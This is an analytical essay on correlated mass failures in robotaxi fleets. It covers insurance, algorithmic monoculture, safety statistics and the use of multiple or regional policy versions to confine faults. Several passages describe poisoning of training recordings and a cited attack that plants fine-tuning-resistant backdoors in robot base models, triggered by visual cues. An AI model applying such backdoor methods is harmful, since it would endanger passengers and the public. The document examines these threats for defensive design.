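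Suppose each failure in the fleet of 1,000 vehicles costs an insurer €10,000. The expected cost is €3.65 million a year, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the actual cost will usually be within about 10% of that. If a shared cause stops all the vehicles together, the insurer pays nothing in about seven years out of ten and at least €10 million in each of the others. It must keep more money in reserve for those years, so its customers will probably pay higher premiums.

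An insurer can't spread the risk by adding customers whose vehicles run the same software, but it can also cover things that fail for other reasons, or buy cover from a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. So correlated failure makes insurance more expensive but not impossible, and a company as rich as Alphabet could pay for many losses itself.

Shannon and colleagues mainly discuss another change, a second "hump" of large losses. Most injury claims today are small, and in Ireland only about 5% exceed €100,000. If automated vehicles prevent minor crashes, a larger share of the remaining claims will come from severe ones. Expensive sensors, greater liability for manufacturers and more passengers per vehicle could also raise the cost of each crash. In the paper's scenarios, large losses grow to between 10% and 40% of injury claims. A 40% reduction in collisions would then raise total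 payouts by 11%, while an 80% reduction would lower them by 40%.

These scenarios are assumptions about the future, not forecasts. The second hump isn't evidence for premise 4 because it concerns single crashes, which could remain independent of each other however large they became. The paper treats large cyberattacks as a separate risk that could disrupt whole companies or cities. The Casualty Actuarial Society's later *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road* gives simultaneous shutdowns during blackouts or fog as an example of a new risk factor.

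### The dispute over monoculture

In farming, a monoculture is a large area planted with one crop, which a single disease can destroy. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decisions depend on one algorithm, for example when every employer screens job applicants with the same software. The usual worry, as with shared driving policies, is that something unexpected will make the algorithm fail everywhere.

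Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose only one of three candidates is any good. The algorithm ranks them correctly 70% of the time and otherwise puts them in random order. A human evaluator ranks them correctly only 50% of the time and otherwise also orders them at random. The algorithm therefore puts the good candidate first in 80% of cases and the human evaluator in 67%.

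One of the two firms hires the good candidate 90% of the time if both use the algorithm, and 92% of the time if each uses its own evaluator. The evaluators are less accurate but do better together because the second can correct the first one's mistake, while a second firm using the algorithm's list repeats it. Yet each firm has a reason to choose the algorithm, whichever method the other firm uses. If the other firm uses the algorithm, a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is 45% with the algorithm and 41% with its own evaluator. If the other firm uses an evaluator, the chance is 54% with the algorithm and 46% with its own evaluator.

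Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the human evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must still be better on average than the second choice on the same list. The firm that hires second must also do better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate.

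Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). He and Hedden reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or many. A candidate whom one firm rejects may also be the best one left for the next. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several independent algorithms contain more information than one of similar quality. But a firm could combine the algorithms into a single shared one that does at least as well, although they doubt whether this is practical. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

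Their reply about jobs doesn't apply to driving. When one applicant is turned down for a job, another gets it, but a crash in Phoenix doesn't prevent one in San Francisco, so no fixed total limits how many vehicles can fail together. A shared policy could also put the same people at risk everywhere. If it often failed to recognise a certain type of wheelchair, for example, people who use that wheelchair would face the same danger from every vehicle in the fleet, whereas human drivers would vary in how well they noticed them.

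Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof doesn't apply directly either, because robotaxis do not take turns choosing from one list. But an independent second judgement is still useful when several vehicles encounter the same situation. The second Waymo vehicle to reach the towed pickup in Phoenix made the same mistake as the first, and a vehicle with a different policy might have avoided it.

Hedden and Raghavan point out, in favour of monoculture, that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when every outcome comes from one algorithm. Similarly, engineers who find a defect in a shared fleet policy know which vehicles have it and can send them all the same repair.

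### Average safety against a rare mass failure

The best argument for accepting the risk of a mass failure is that robotaxis may prevent many ordinary crashes. The latest published comparison comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company's vehicles had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. By this estimate, they had 841 fewer injury crashes over that distance, including 55 fewer that caused serious injury or death.

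Waymo calculated these figures from the crash reports it must file with NHTSA. It adjusted the human crash rate for the areas where its vehicles drive and for injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the size of the benefit depends on them. Quartz (2026) adds that the vehicles drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

Other studies have also found fewer insurance claims and crashes for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major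 Cities* (2026), IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin.

A simple calculation shows what a mass failure would have to do to cancel the benefit. In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. At the rates above, its vehicles would prevent about 645 injury crashes a year, of which about 42 would be serious. If a mass failure has a yearly probability q and causes M extra crashes, it cancels the benefit when

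q · M = crashes prevented per year

The table applies this to a fleet of 3,800 vehicles. The percentages assume that no vehicle crashes more than once.

| Average frequency of a mass failure | Injury crashes needed to cancel the benefit | Serious crashes needed to cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 645 (17% of vehicles) | 42 (1% of vehicles) |
| Once in 10 years | 6,450 (more than the whole fleet) | 420 (11% of vehicles) |
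| Once in 100 years | 64,500 (more than the whole fleet) | 4,200 (more than the whole fleet) |

The benefit is hard to cancel when injuries of any kind are counted. For that to happen, every vehicle would have to injure someone on the same day about once every six years. The margin is much smaller for serious injuries, because human drivers cause far fewer of them, so there are fewer to prevent. One mass failure a decade would cancel the benefit if one vehicle in nine seriously injured or killed someone.

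No known incident comes close to that. The hypothetical defect described earlier, which made vehicles cross dark junctions without giving way, would have caused about 700 failures during the San Francisco blackout. If one in twenty had injured someone, the resulting 35 crashes would have offset about three weeks of the benefit.

Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about how often mass failures happen. The miles in the IIHS study begin in 2021, so by mid-2026 the company had driven without human drivers for at least five and a half years, with no mass crash. But a fleet that had one every ten years on average would still have a 58% chance of going that long without one. Waymo's fleet was also much smaller for most of that period, and its software has changed many times.

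The calculation also leaves out some of the harm that premise 4 is about, because Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its own vehicle. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance, or two other cars collide while trying to pass it, the calculation doesn't include the harm. The same is true of these harms when a hundred robotaxis stall at once and block a city for an evening.

Public reaction can add to the harm. After the stoppage in Wuhan, China stopped issuing new permits for months. If a regulator took a fleet of Waymo's size off the road for three months and human drivers made the trips instead, there would be about 160 more injury crashes, assuming the same rates.

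If harm grows in proportion to the number of failures, fleet size doesn't affect the percentages in the table. A fleet ten times as large would prevent ten times as many crashes and could cause ten times as many in a mass failure. But if harm grows with the square of the number of failures, as it roughly does when stalled cars wait for the same tow trucks, the larger fleet could do a hundred times as much harm in one evening.

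## Model diversity within a fleet

If the harm from a mass failure grows faster than the number of machines that fail, an operator can reduce the harm by limiting each fault to part of the fleet. One way is model diversity, which means running several separately built versions of the policy at once. A corrupted update to one version then affects only the machines that run it. This works only if the other versions don't have the same corruption, so the value of diversity depends on what the versions still share.

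### One version compared with four

Suppose a fleet has K versions and runs each on an equal number of vehicles. On any day, there is a probability c that a shared source, such as poisoned recordings in a common training pool, corrupts all the versions. If it does not, each version still has a probability u of becoming corrupted by itself. Suppose also that every vehicle with a corrupted version fails that day. The whole fleet then fails with probability

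c + (1 − c)u^K

and at least one version fails with probability

c + (1 − c)[1 − (1 − u)^K]

Here u^K is the chance that every version is corrupted separately on the same day, and (1 − u)^K is the chance that none is. Both shrink as the number of versions, K, grows, but the effect of the shared source stays the same.

In the table, c is 0.0002 and u is 0.0008, so each version has a probability of about 0.001 of failing on any given day. That matches the earlier fleet of 1,000 vehicles, which a shared cause stopped about once every three years. The last column assumes, as before, that n failures in a day do n² harm.

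| Versions | Whole fleet fails | At least one version fails | Expected daily harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 2.7 years | once in 2.7 years | 1,000 |
| 2 | once in 14 years | once in 18 months | 600 |
| 4 | once in 14 years | once in 10 months | 400 |
| 10 | once in 14 years | once in 4 months | 280 |

Running four versions instead of one makes failures of the whole fleet one-fifth as common, but it makes days on which some version fails 3.4 times as common. The expected share of the fleet that fails stays at c + (1 − c)u, or about 0.1% a day, for any K, because each vehicle still runs one version with the same chance of corruption as before.

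Diversity among vehicles therefore divides failures into smaller groups without preventing any. This helps if premise 4 is true of those failures. If harm grows in proportion to the number of failures, four versions result in the same harm as one. If it grows with the square root, four versions result in 1.8 times as much. If it grows with the square, the expected harm in a fleet of N vehicles running K versions is roughly N²(c + u/K), so adding versions reduces only the part that comes from u and leaves the 200 units of daily harm from the shared source unchanged.

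Smaller groups can also keep roads open. Under the formula from the Manhattan study, twelve stopped vehicles per lane have a 98% chance of closing a one-kilometre, two-lane road. Suppose the operator mixes four versions among the vehicles in the same city, which is known as interleaving, and only one version fails. Three vehicles then stop in each lane instead of twelve, and the chance of closure falls to 22%.

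The benefit of running several versions depends on how much of the risk comes from shared sources. If the shared risk c were 0.0008 and the version-specific risk u were 0.0002, four versions would reduce failures of the whole fleet by only 20%. An operator can choose the number of versions K, but c depends on how the developer builds them.

### What the versions should not share

Versions of the policy can differ in architecture, training recordings, base model, labels, simulator, or the team and tools that produce them. Each difference protects against only some corruptions.

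| What differs | Corruption it can confine to one version | Corruption that can still reach every version |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A coding error in one model | Poisoned or mislabelled recordings |
| Training recordings | Poisoned recordings from one group of vehicles | A backdoor in a common base model |
| Base model | A backdoor in one base model | Poisoned fleet recordings |
| Labels | A mistake in one set of labelling instructions | Scenes staged in front of the cameras |
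| Simulator | An unrealistic simulated scene | Errors in real recordings |
| Team and tools | A fault in one training pipeline, or a break-in at one server | Situations that are difficult for everyone |

Using different architectures is probably the weakest protection against poisoned data, because two architectures trained on the same poisoned pool may both learn the defect. In the *State Backdoor* experiments, the same type of poison corrupted all five models. Huang and colleagues chose four robot policies that produce movements in different ways. For example, one predicts small, separate steps in sequence, while another predicts a stretch of continuous movement at once. All four learn from demonstrations, so bad demonstrations can corrupt any of them.

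Separate fleet recordings don't help if the corruption is already in the base model. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes an attack that finds the parts of the base model that change least during fine-tuning and places a backdoor there. In tests on three widely used robot models, the backdoor remained largely intact after fine-tuning on clean data. The attack requires control of the base model, so it is harder to carry out than poisoning a few recordings. But if several robot companies start from the same free model, one successful attack could reach all their fleets.

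Honest errors can spread through labels and tools in the same way. If a contractor uses the same written instructions to label two sets of recordings, a mistake in the instructions affects both. If a training program pairs old commands with new camera images, every version trained with that program learns from the mismatched pairs. Collective Experience Learning raises this as a possible problem with its own training program. And if all the finished models are on one server, one intruder can replace them all.

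Buying policies from two suppliers would remove only some of these links. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what AI systems that write and check software can share, including training data, base model and the method used to check their output. A second supplier brings a different training procedure and perhaps a different base model, but both suppliers may have trained on the same public data. The same is probably true of robot policies, many of which start from public collections of recordings.

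### Training on separate data

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether a developer with only one dataset could train several accurate models that all fail on the same input as rarely as if each had been trained on its own dataset.

Training several models on the same data can make them less likely to all fail on the same input. This works when a mistake results from random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, and most other choices would have avoided it. Cohen and colleagues prove this for learning methods whose predictions, once the random choices are fixed, hardly depend on which sample of data they receive. For these methods, the chance that all the models fail on an input shrinks exponentially with the number of models, provided that a single model is accurate enough on that input.

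If the mistake comes from the data, training again does little. Suppose a type of scene makes up a share p of all scenes. The chance that m randomly collected recordings include no example of it is

(1 − p)^m

If a situation appears in one in 100,000 recordings, a dataset of 100,000 recordings has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Any model trained on a dataset with no example lacks the information it needs, so ten models are no better than one. To reduce the chance to 1%, the developer needs about 460,000 recordings. Cohen and colleagues prove that some learning problems require this sort of increase in data whatever method the developer uses.

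Training each model on an independent dataset makes it less likely that all of them fail together. If a model trained on n recordings has a probability q of failing in a particular scene, then t models, each trained on its own independent set of n recordings, all fail there with probability q^t. With four models and a q of 10%, this is one in 10,000, but the developer has to collect four times as much data.

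A developer with a fixed amount of data can split it in half and train two models. Each will usually be less accurate than one model trained on all the data. But in an idealised problem, where some available model would make no errors, the worst-case rate of both models failing on the same input is in theory lower than that of the single model failing. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that splitting may be better where joint failure would be catastrophic.

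This result is less helpful for a fleet than it sounds, because it counts only the failures that both models share. If a vehicle crashes because it has the less accurate model, it doesn't help its passengers that another vehicle would have driven correctly.

Splitting the training data among versions also affects poisoning, which Cohen and colleagues do not study. Suppose one hijacked vehicle supplies 250 poisoned recordings and the operator randomly divides the pool into four equal parts, one for each version. Each version then receives about 62 poisoned recordings. In the language-model experiments, poisoning worked with 250 documents but failed with 100. If the number of poisoned examples matters as much for robots, the poisoning could fail in all four versions. If their share of the data matters instead, each version is as vulnerable as a single version trained on the whole pool, because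 the share is about the same in each part.

The operator could instead assign each vehicle's recordings to a single version. All 250 bad recordings would then reach only one of the four versions. That version would be at greater risk because it has only a quarter as much clean data, but the poison could not spread to the other three through the training recordings. This protects more dependably against a single local source. An attacker who knew of the arrangement could still hijack a vehicle from each group, but that takes more work.

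Versions trained on separate recordings can still fail together if they share a base model, even one without a backdoor. Suppose one base model in ten has a weakness that makes each version built on it fail in a certain scene half the time, while versions built on the other nine never fail there. A version built on a randomly chosen base model then has a 5% chance of failing in that scene. The chance that two versions both fail is 0.25% if their base models are chosen separately and 2.5% if they share one. Cohen and colleagues show more generally that sharing a base model in this way can raise the chance of joint failure but never lower it.

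### Experiments with separately written programs

Engineers studied a related idea, N-version programming, long before robots learned from data. N teams write separate programs from the same requirements, all the programs run on each input, and the system follows the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million.

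Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for an imaginary missile defence system, which had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

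Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. In the early analysis, every shared mistake appeared at both universities, so none came from a single teacher or course.

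Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. They had originally concluded only that the versions' failures were not independent for this one problem. They left open whether other problems would give the same result and did not claim that the method was useless.

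Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Let θ be the share of all possible programs that fail on a given input. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average. Independence predicts only (E[θ])². The variance, Var(θ), is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so any input that is harder than the rest makes joint failures more common. The earlier formula for the correlation between vehicles has the same structure, but there the chance of meeting the activation condition varied between days instead of difficulty varying between inputs.

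Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they assumed a distribution. In one example, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, the hardest inputs make 10% of programs fail, and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Two random programs then both fail on about six inputs in a million, 150 times as many as if their failures were independent. To keep wrong majority decisions below one in a billion, a system would need 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent. If more than half of all programs fail on some inputs, adding programs can make the system worse.

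A scene in which a tow truck pulls a pickup backwards may be a hard input for any driving policy that has learned from vehicles moving in the direction they face. A second, separately built policy might therefore have hit the pickup in Phoenix too.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI systems instead of students. They gave the original requirements to 23 language models, each working through one of five coding agents, and asked each model to write the program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in the million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same test case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

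Programs written in different languages often contained the same mistakes. The team compared 146 pairs of such programs, all of which had failed at least once. In 81 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common error was to calculate the circle through three points when the requirements called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for 56% of all the failures. Without it, a single program would have averaged about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, probably because at least two of their members had made the same circle mistake.

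*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) is broader, covering 224 programming problems and twelve models. Groups of three and five programs achieved 43% and 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given. Groups written entirely by one model achieved less than 30%.

In these experiments, none of which involved poisoned data or driving, builders who shared requirements and faced the same difficulties tended to make some of the same honest mistakes. This suggests that an operator shouldn't set c close to zero just because its versions look different. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) reaches a similar view about groups of AI systems that vote on changes to computer infrastructure. It treats using different models, suppliers and instructions as a possible way to reduce shared errors, but an operator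 has to measure its effect.

### A second system inside each vehicle

Voting can correct a faulty program because several programs receive the same input. When a fleet splits four versions among its vehicles, each vehicle runs only one, so no other program can correct it. An operator can also build diversity into each vehicle, which can prevent harm as well as limit it to part of the fleet.

Knight and Leveson describe an early example from aviation, the Airbus A310, which runs two different programs on different microprocessors to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give the wings extra lift at low speed. The system continuously compares the programs' outputs. If they differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and backup procedures allow the aircraft to continue and land safely. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals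 around Gothenburg, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red.

Both systems have a safe response to disagreement, but a car in the middle of a junction may not. Two good driving policies will also often disagree harmlessly. One might pass a parked van on the left while the other waits behind it, and a compromise between the two could be worse than either. A simpler design combines one driving policy with a safety system with a narrower job, such as braking before a collision. If engineers write the safety system's rules by hand and don't train it on fleet data, poisoned recordings can't corrupt it.

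How much this adds depends on whether the two systems struggle in the same situations. Ghanem gives a formula for software and its checkers that also fits this case. Let b be the chance that the driving policy makes a dangerous move in a given situation, and t the chance that the safety system fails to stop it. On average, a dangerous move gets through with probability

E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if b and t tend to be high in the same situations. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous move in one situation in 10,000 and the safety system misses one in 100. If these failures were independent, both would occur in one situation in a million. But if it rains 10% of the time and both systems are eleven times more likely to fail in rain than in dry weather, the figure is 3.25 in a million.

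Engineers can measure this effect by comparing how often the safety system misses the policy's own dangerous moves with how often it misses dangerous moves that testers planted. A ratio of 1 is consistent with independence, and in the rain example the ratio is 3.25.

In the earlier example of a cluster, about 1,250 vehicles failed on one day. If the cue that activates the defect doesn't affect the safety system, and that system misses one dangerous move in 100, only about a dozen vehicles do harm and the rest brake or stop. But more than 1,200 sudden stops in one day could still block a city, since far fewer stops did so in Wuhan.

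A narrow safety system also misses hazards its designers didn't include. A system that only prevents collisions would probably not have kept Waymo's vehicles from driving past ramp-closure signs, because the road immediately ahead was clear. If every vehicle has the same safety system, it becomes a new shared component. A fault that makes it detect nonexistent obstacles in low evening sun could stop the whole fleet, whichever driving policies the vehicles have.

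### What several versions cost

N versions of a program traditionally cost around N times as much as one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), although coding agents have made extra versions much cheaper to write. Coding agents don't make it cheaper to gather evidence that a driving policy is safe, because each version needs its own test miles.

The 3,800-vehicle fleet in the earlier safety calculations drives 570,000 miles a day. The table shows how long that fleet would take to drive three of the distances from those calculations, each without a death. The shortest distance applies to an update that is almost certainly no worse than its predecessor, and the longest is RAND's figure.

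| Miles required for each version | One version on the whole fleet | Four versions on a quarter of the fleet each |
|---|---|---|
| 19 million | 33 days | 133 days |
| 69 million | 4 months | 16 months |
| 275 million | 16 months | 5.3 years |

If a company with four versions replaced each one after eleven weeks, as Waymo did with its school-bus release, it could not drive even the shortest distance with each version before replacing it. It would have to release updates less often, accept weaker evidence or pay for more test driving.

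The versions can share some work, such as sensor tests and a library of simulated scenes. Developers fix the defects that shared tests reveal, so each version becomes more reliable. But the versions may also become more alike, since defects that the tests can't reveal may remain in all of them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

No test programme can prove that the versions fail independently. If two versions each have one fatal failure per 100 million miles, independence predicts that both would fail on the same mile once in 10 million billion miles. At 208 million miles a year, covering that distance would take about 48 million years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for such reliable software,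 and that other arguments are too weak to let engineers take it for granted.

Separating training data can also make each policy less reliable. Sixteen of the packing robots trained a much less reliable policy than 96 did. A robotaxi company would probably lose much less reliability by splitting its data, because a quarter of a very large pool is still large. It could also share recordings that its staff have checked carefully and separate only the rest, although any corruption the staff missed would then reach every version.

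At Waymo's reported mileage and crash rate, its vehicles have about 139 injury crashes a year. If less data or a second-best architecture raised the average version's injury crash rate by 10%, there would be about 14 more each year.

In the K-version model, the expected number of whole-fleet failures over about 14 years is five if the fleet runs one version. With four versions, the expected numbers are one failure of the whole fleet and sixteen failures of a quarter of it. Using four versions would therefore replace four large failures with sixteen small ones, but it would also lead to about 190 extra injury crashes. If harm grows with the square of the number of vehicles that fail, the sixteen small failures together do a quarter as much harm as the four large ones. Whether that reduction justifies the extra crashes depends on how bad a large failure would be. It almost certainly would not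 if each large failure only stalled cars for an hour.

Using several versions also makes a fleet harder to run. Remote staff need to know which version a vehicle has before they can predict what it will do. Firefighters and police officers have to deal with vehicles that respond differently to the same hand signal, and two robotaxis that meet in a narrow street may differ in when they give way. A defect that all the versions share may have to be repaired and tested separately in each one.

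If one version turns out to be dangerous, though, the operator can move its vehicles to another that doesn't have the defect instead of taking them off the road. It can do this quickly only if it has already tested the replacement on the same vehicles and in the same places.

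## Regional models

An operator with several versions of its policy can assign them to vehicles by region. A regional model is a version that a developer trains or adapts for one area and uses only there. It may drive better in that area because roads, signs, weather and driving habits differ between cities. Using regional models may also keep a corruption in one region from spreading to others, but how well this works depends on what the regions still share.

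### Three ways to fit a policy to a region

A developer can train a separate model for each region, using only that region's recordings. If someone poisons recordings in Phoenix, only the Phoenix model learns from them. A fault in shared labelling instructions, training programs or servers can still reach every model. Fully separate models are probably rare, because developers of robot policies usually start from a broadly trained base model.

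A developer can also build one shared base and fine-tune a copy of it for each region. If the developer uses Phoenix recordings only to fine-tune the Phoenix version, poisoned recordings affect only that version. But a corrupted base goes into every regional version. To improve the base from time to time, the developer would naturally train it on recordings from all regions, and corruption in the Phoenix recordings can then reach every city. This is hard to prevent because the shared base is also how the other cities benefit from Phoenix's recordings.

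The simplest arrangement is one model with regional maps or settings. Poisoned recordings from Phoenix go into the shared training pool and can affect the whole fleet. Only errors in the maps or settings stay local, such as a map that shows a closed ramp as open. Once a defect is known, settings can still limit the damage. For example, an operator can keep its vehicles off the freeways in one state so that a freeway defect has no effect there, although it remains in the model.

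| Design | Where poisoned Phoenix recordings can travel | What can still corrupt every region |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regional models | The Phoenix model only | Shared labels, training programs or servers |
| Shared base, fine-tuned for each region | The Phoenix version, and every version if the recordings go into the next base | A corrupted base, and the same shared labels, programs or servers |
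| One model with regional maps or settings | Every region | Any corruption of the model |

### Whether fine-tuning removes corruption from the base

A shared base would be less of a risk if regional fine-tuning reliably removed its defects. *Inject Once Survive Later* measured how much of a backdoor remains in a robot arm's policy after fine-tuning on clean demonstrations. The team scored each backdoor with

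A = (1 − s′/s′₀) · (s/s₀)

where s and s′ are the corrupted policy's success rates without and with the cue, and s₀ and s′₀ are the same rates for a clean policy. A score of 100% means that the robot always fails when the cue is present and otherwise works as well as a clean one.

In simulation, a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning scored 95.3% after fine-tuning on the OpenVLA model and 85.9% on π0.5. On a real arm it scored 79.8%, although even a clean policy completed only 29% of its attempts there. The corrupted policy completed 28% without the cue and about 5% with it.

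Backdoors from three older methods, which were not designed to survive fine-tuning, scored only 7.8%, 27.4% and 31.7% on OpenVLA. But a weakened backdoor can still be dangerous. In one set of tasks, the policy with the highest-scoring of these backdoors succeeded 92.4% of the time without the cue and 54.0% with it. A similar failure rate in response to a certain road sign would be unacceptable in a vehicle.

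The team also tried simple defences against its own backdoor. It compressed the camera images, added noise to them, and reset up to a fifth of the model's components. The score stayed above 87% with each defence.

These results concern deliberate attacks on the base model. An accidental defect would probably behave more like the older backdoors, since nobody designed it to last. However, the paper's experiments used robots, not vehicles, and the fine-tuning prepared them for new sets of tasks. Adapting a driving model from one city to another may change it less and so leave more of a defect in place.

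Even fairly effective fine-tuning would be unlikely to remove a defect from a whole fleet. If it had a two-in-three chance of removing the defect from each of ten regional versions, independently, the chance of removing it from all ten would be (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. As with ordinary retraining, the defect is most likely to remain where local recordings rarely contradict it, so poor handling of floods might persist in a dry city until the first big storm.

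### Ten cities and ten versions

Suppose an operator has 300 vehicles in each of ten cities and runs ten versions of its policy, each on 300 vehicles. If a version is corrupted, every vehicle that runs it stops. Each city can quickly recover 50 stopped vehicles, and any others have to wait in the road.

If each city has its own version, one corrupted version stops 300 vehicles in one city. The crews there recover 50 and leave 250 waiting, while the other nine cities are unaffected. If the operator instead interleaves the versions, so that every city has 30 vehicles on each one, the same corruption stops 30 vehicles in every city, and each city can recover them quickly. Either way, 300 vehicles stop, but interleaving uses ten cities' crews instead of one.

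More generally, suppose r versions fail at once and each city can recover C vehicles, where C is less than 300. The number of vehicles left waiting is r(300 − C) if each city has its own version. If the versions are interleaved, it is 10(30r − C), or zero if that expression is negative. The table uses C = 50.

| Versions that fail at once | Each city has its own version | Versions interleaved |
|---|---|---|
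| 1 | 250 vehicles wait, all in one city | None wait |
| 2 | 500 wait, in two cities | 100 wait, ten in every city |
| 5 | 1,250 wait, in five cities | 1,000 wait, 100 in every city |
| 10 | 2,500 wait, 250 in every city | 2,500 wait, 250 in every city |

Interleaving never leaves more vehicles waiting than city versions do, but it can push more cities past their recovery limit. When two versions fail, interleaving leaves ten vehicles waiting in every city, while city versions leave 250 waiting in each of two cities. Most people would probably prefer interleaving in this case, unless even a few vehicles beyond the limit would block the way to a hospital. Then it is better to overwhelm two cities than ten. If each city can recover only 20 vehicles, interleaving also overwhelms more cities when a single version fails.

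At the daily probabilities used earlier for a fleet with several versions, two of the ten versions would fail independently on the same day only about once in 95 years. A shared source would corrupt all ten about once in 14 years, and how the operator had distributed them would then make no difference. City versions would therefore do better mostly when the failure comes from something that only some versions share, such as a base model used for two of them.

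City versions also do better than interleaving when each extra stopped vehicle in a city adds less harm than the one before. If harm grows with the square root of the number stopped in a city, interleaving causes about three times as much harm, because it disrupts ten cities instead of one. If harm grows with the square, interleaving causes one-tenth as much. City versions are less risky if nearby cities can lend crews. If each of the other nine cities sent enough help to recover 25 vehicles, only 25 of the 300 would still be waiting. That might work for neighbouring towns, but crews from Atlanta can't reach Phoenix in time.

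Local authorities may see the choice differently from the operator. A city with its own version has a tenth as many failures as it would with interleaving, but each one stops ten times as many of its vehicles. The mayor of a city that has never had a failure might object to interleaving because the city would then share the failures of nine others.

The comparison so far assumes that every vehicle with the corrupted version stops, wherever it is. Interleaving looks even better if the activation condition is local. Suppose poisoned recordings train a version to stop at a type of sign that exists only in Phoenix. If this is the Phoenix version, all 300 vehicles that carry the defect are in the one city that has the sign. If the operator interleaves the same version, only 30 of them are in Phoenix, and the other 270 never encounter the sign. Regional training therefore keeps a defect in one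 region but tends to put it where its activation condition is most common, so more of the vehicles that carry the defect will display it.

With interleaving, however, a version used in ten cities can't be specialised for one of them. An operator could combine the two approaches by running several versions in each city, all adapted to that city. To keep any single failure to 50 vehicles, it would need six versions per city, or 60 in all, each with its own testing costs.

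Real fleets are also less evenly spread than the one in this example. Waymo served 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), so the 3,871 vehicles in its construction-zone recall would average about 280 per city, similar to the average in the example. But 829 of its vehicles spent time in the part of San Francisco affected by the December blackout. A corrupted version used only in San Francisco could therefore have stopped at least 829 vehicles, and the city would need 17 versions to limit each failure to 50 vehicles.

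### What regions lose by learning separately

Regional training is at the greatest disadvantage when the events that matter are rare. Wang and colleagues argue for pooling data partly because a single robot encounters only a small part of the conditions that a fleet does, and the fleet's data also includes rare cases. The same applies to one city compared with a whole fleet. Suppose a hazard appears once in 10 million miles and each vehicle drives 150 miles a day. The ten-city fleet of 3,000 vehicles encounters the hazard about every three weeks, but a city with 300 vehicles encounters it less than once every seven months. If the policy needs 50 examples to learn the right response, the fleet collects them in about three years and the city in about thirty.

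New and small regions have the most difficulty, as the smaller groups of packing robots did. A city where service has just started may have no driverless recordings of its own, so a model can't be trained on those alone. A shared base solves most of this problem, because the regional recordings are then needed only for what is different about the place.

It also takes longer to apply a fix across separate models. Even with shared software, Waymo's construction-zone fix came too late to prevent the Bay Area incidents that followed those in Phoenix. With regional models, engineers would have had to train and test the Bay Area model separately, even after solving the problem in Phoenix.

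Developers could speed this up by sharing tests instead of training data. Engineers could turn the closed ramp in Phoenix into a simulated scene and run every regional version through it. A version that failed would still need retraining, but its developers would know about the problem before their own vehicles encountered it. Poisoned recordings would also do less damage, because they could produce a misleading test but wouldn't directly train harmful behaviour into the other versions.

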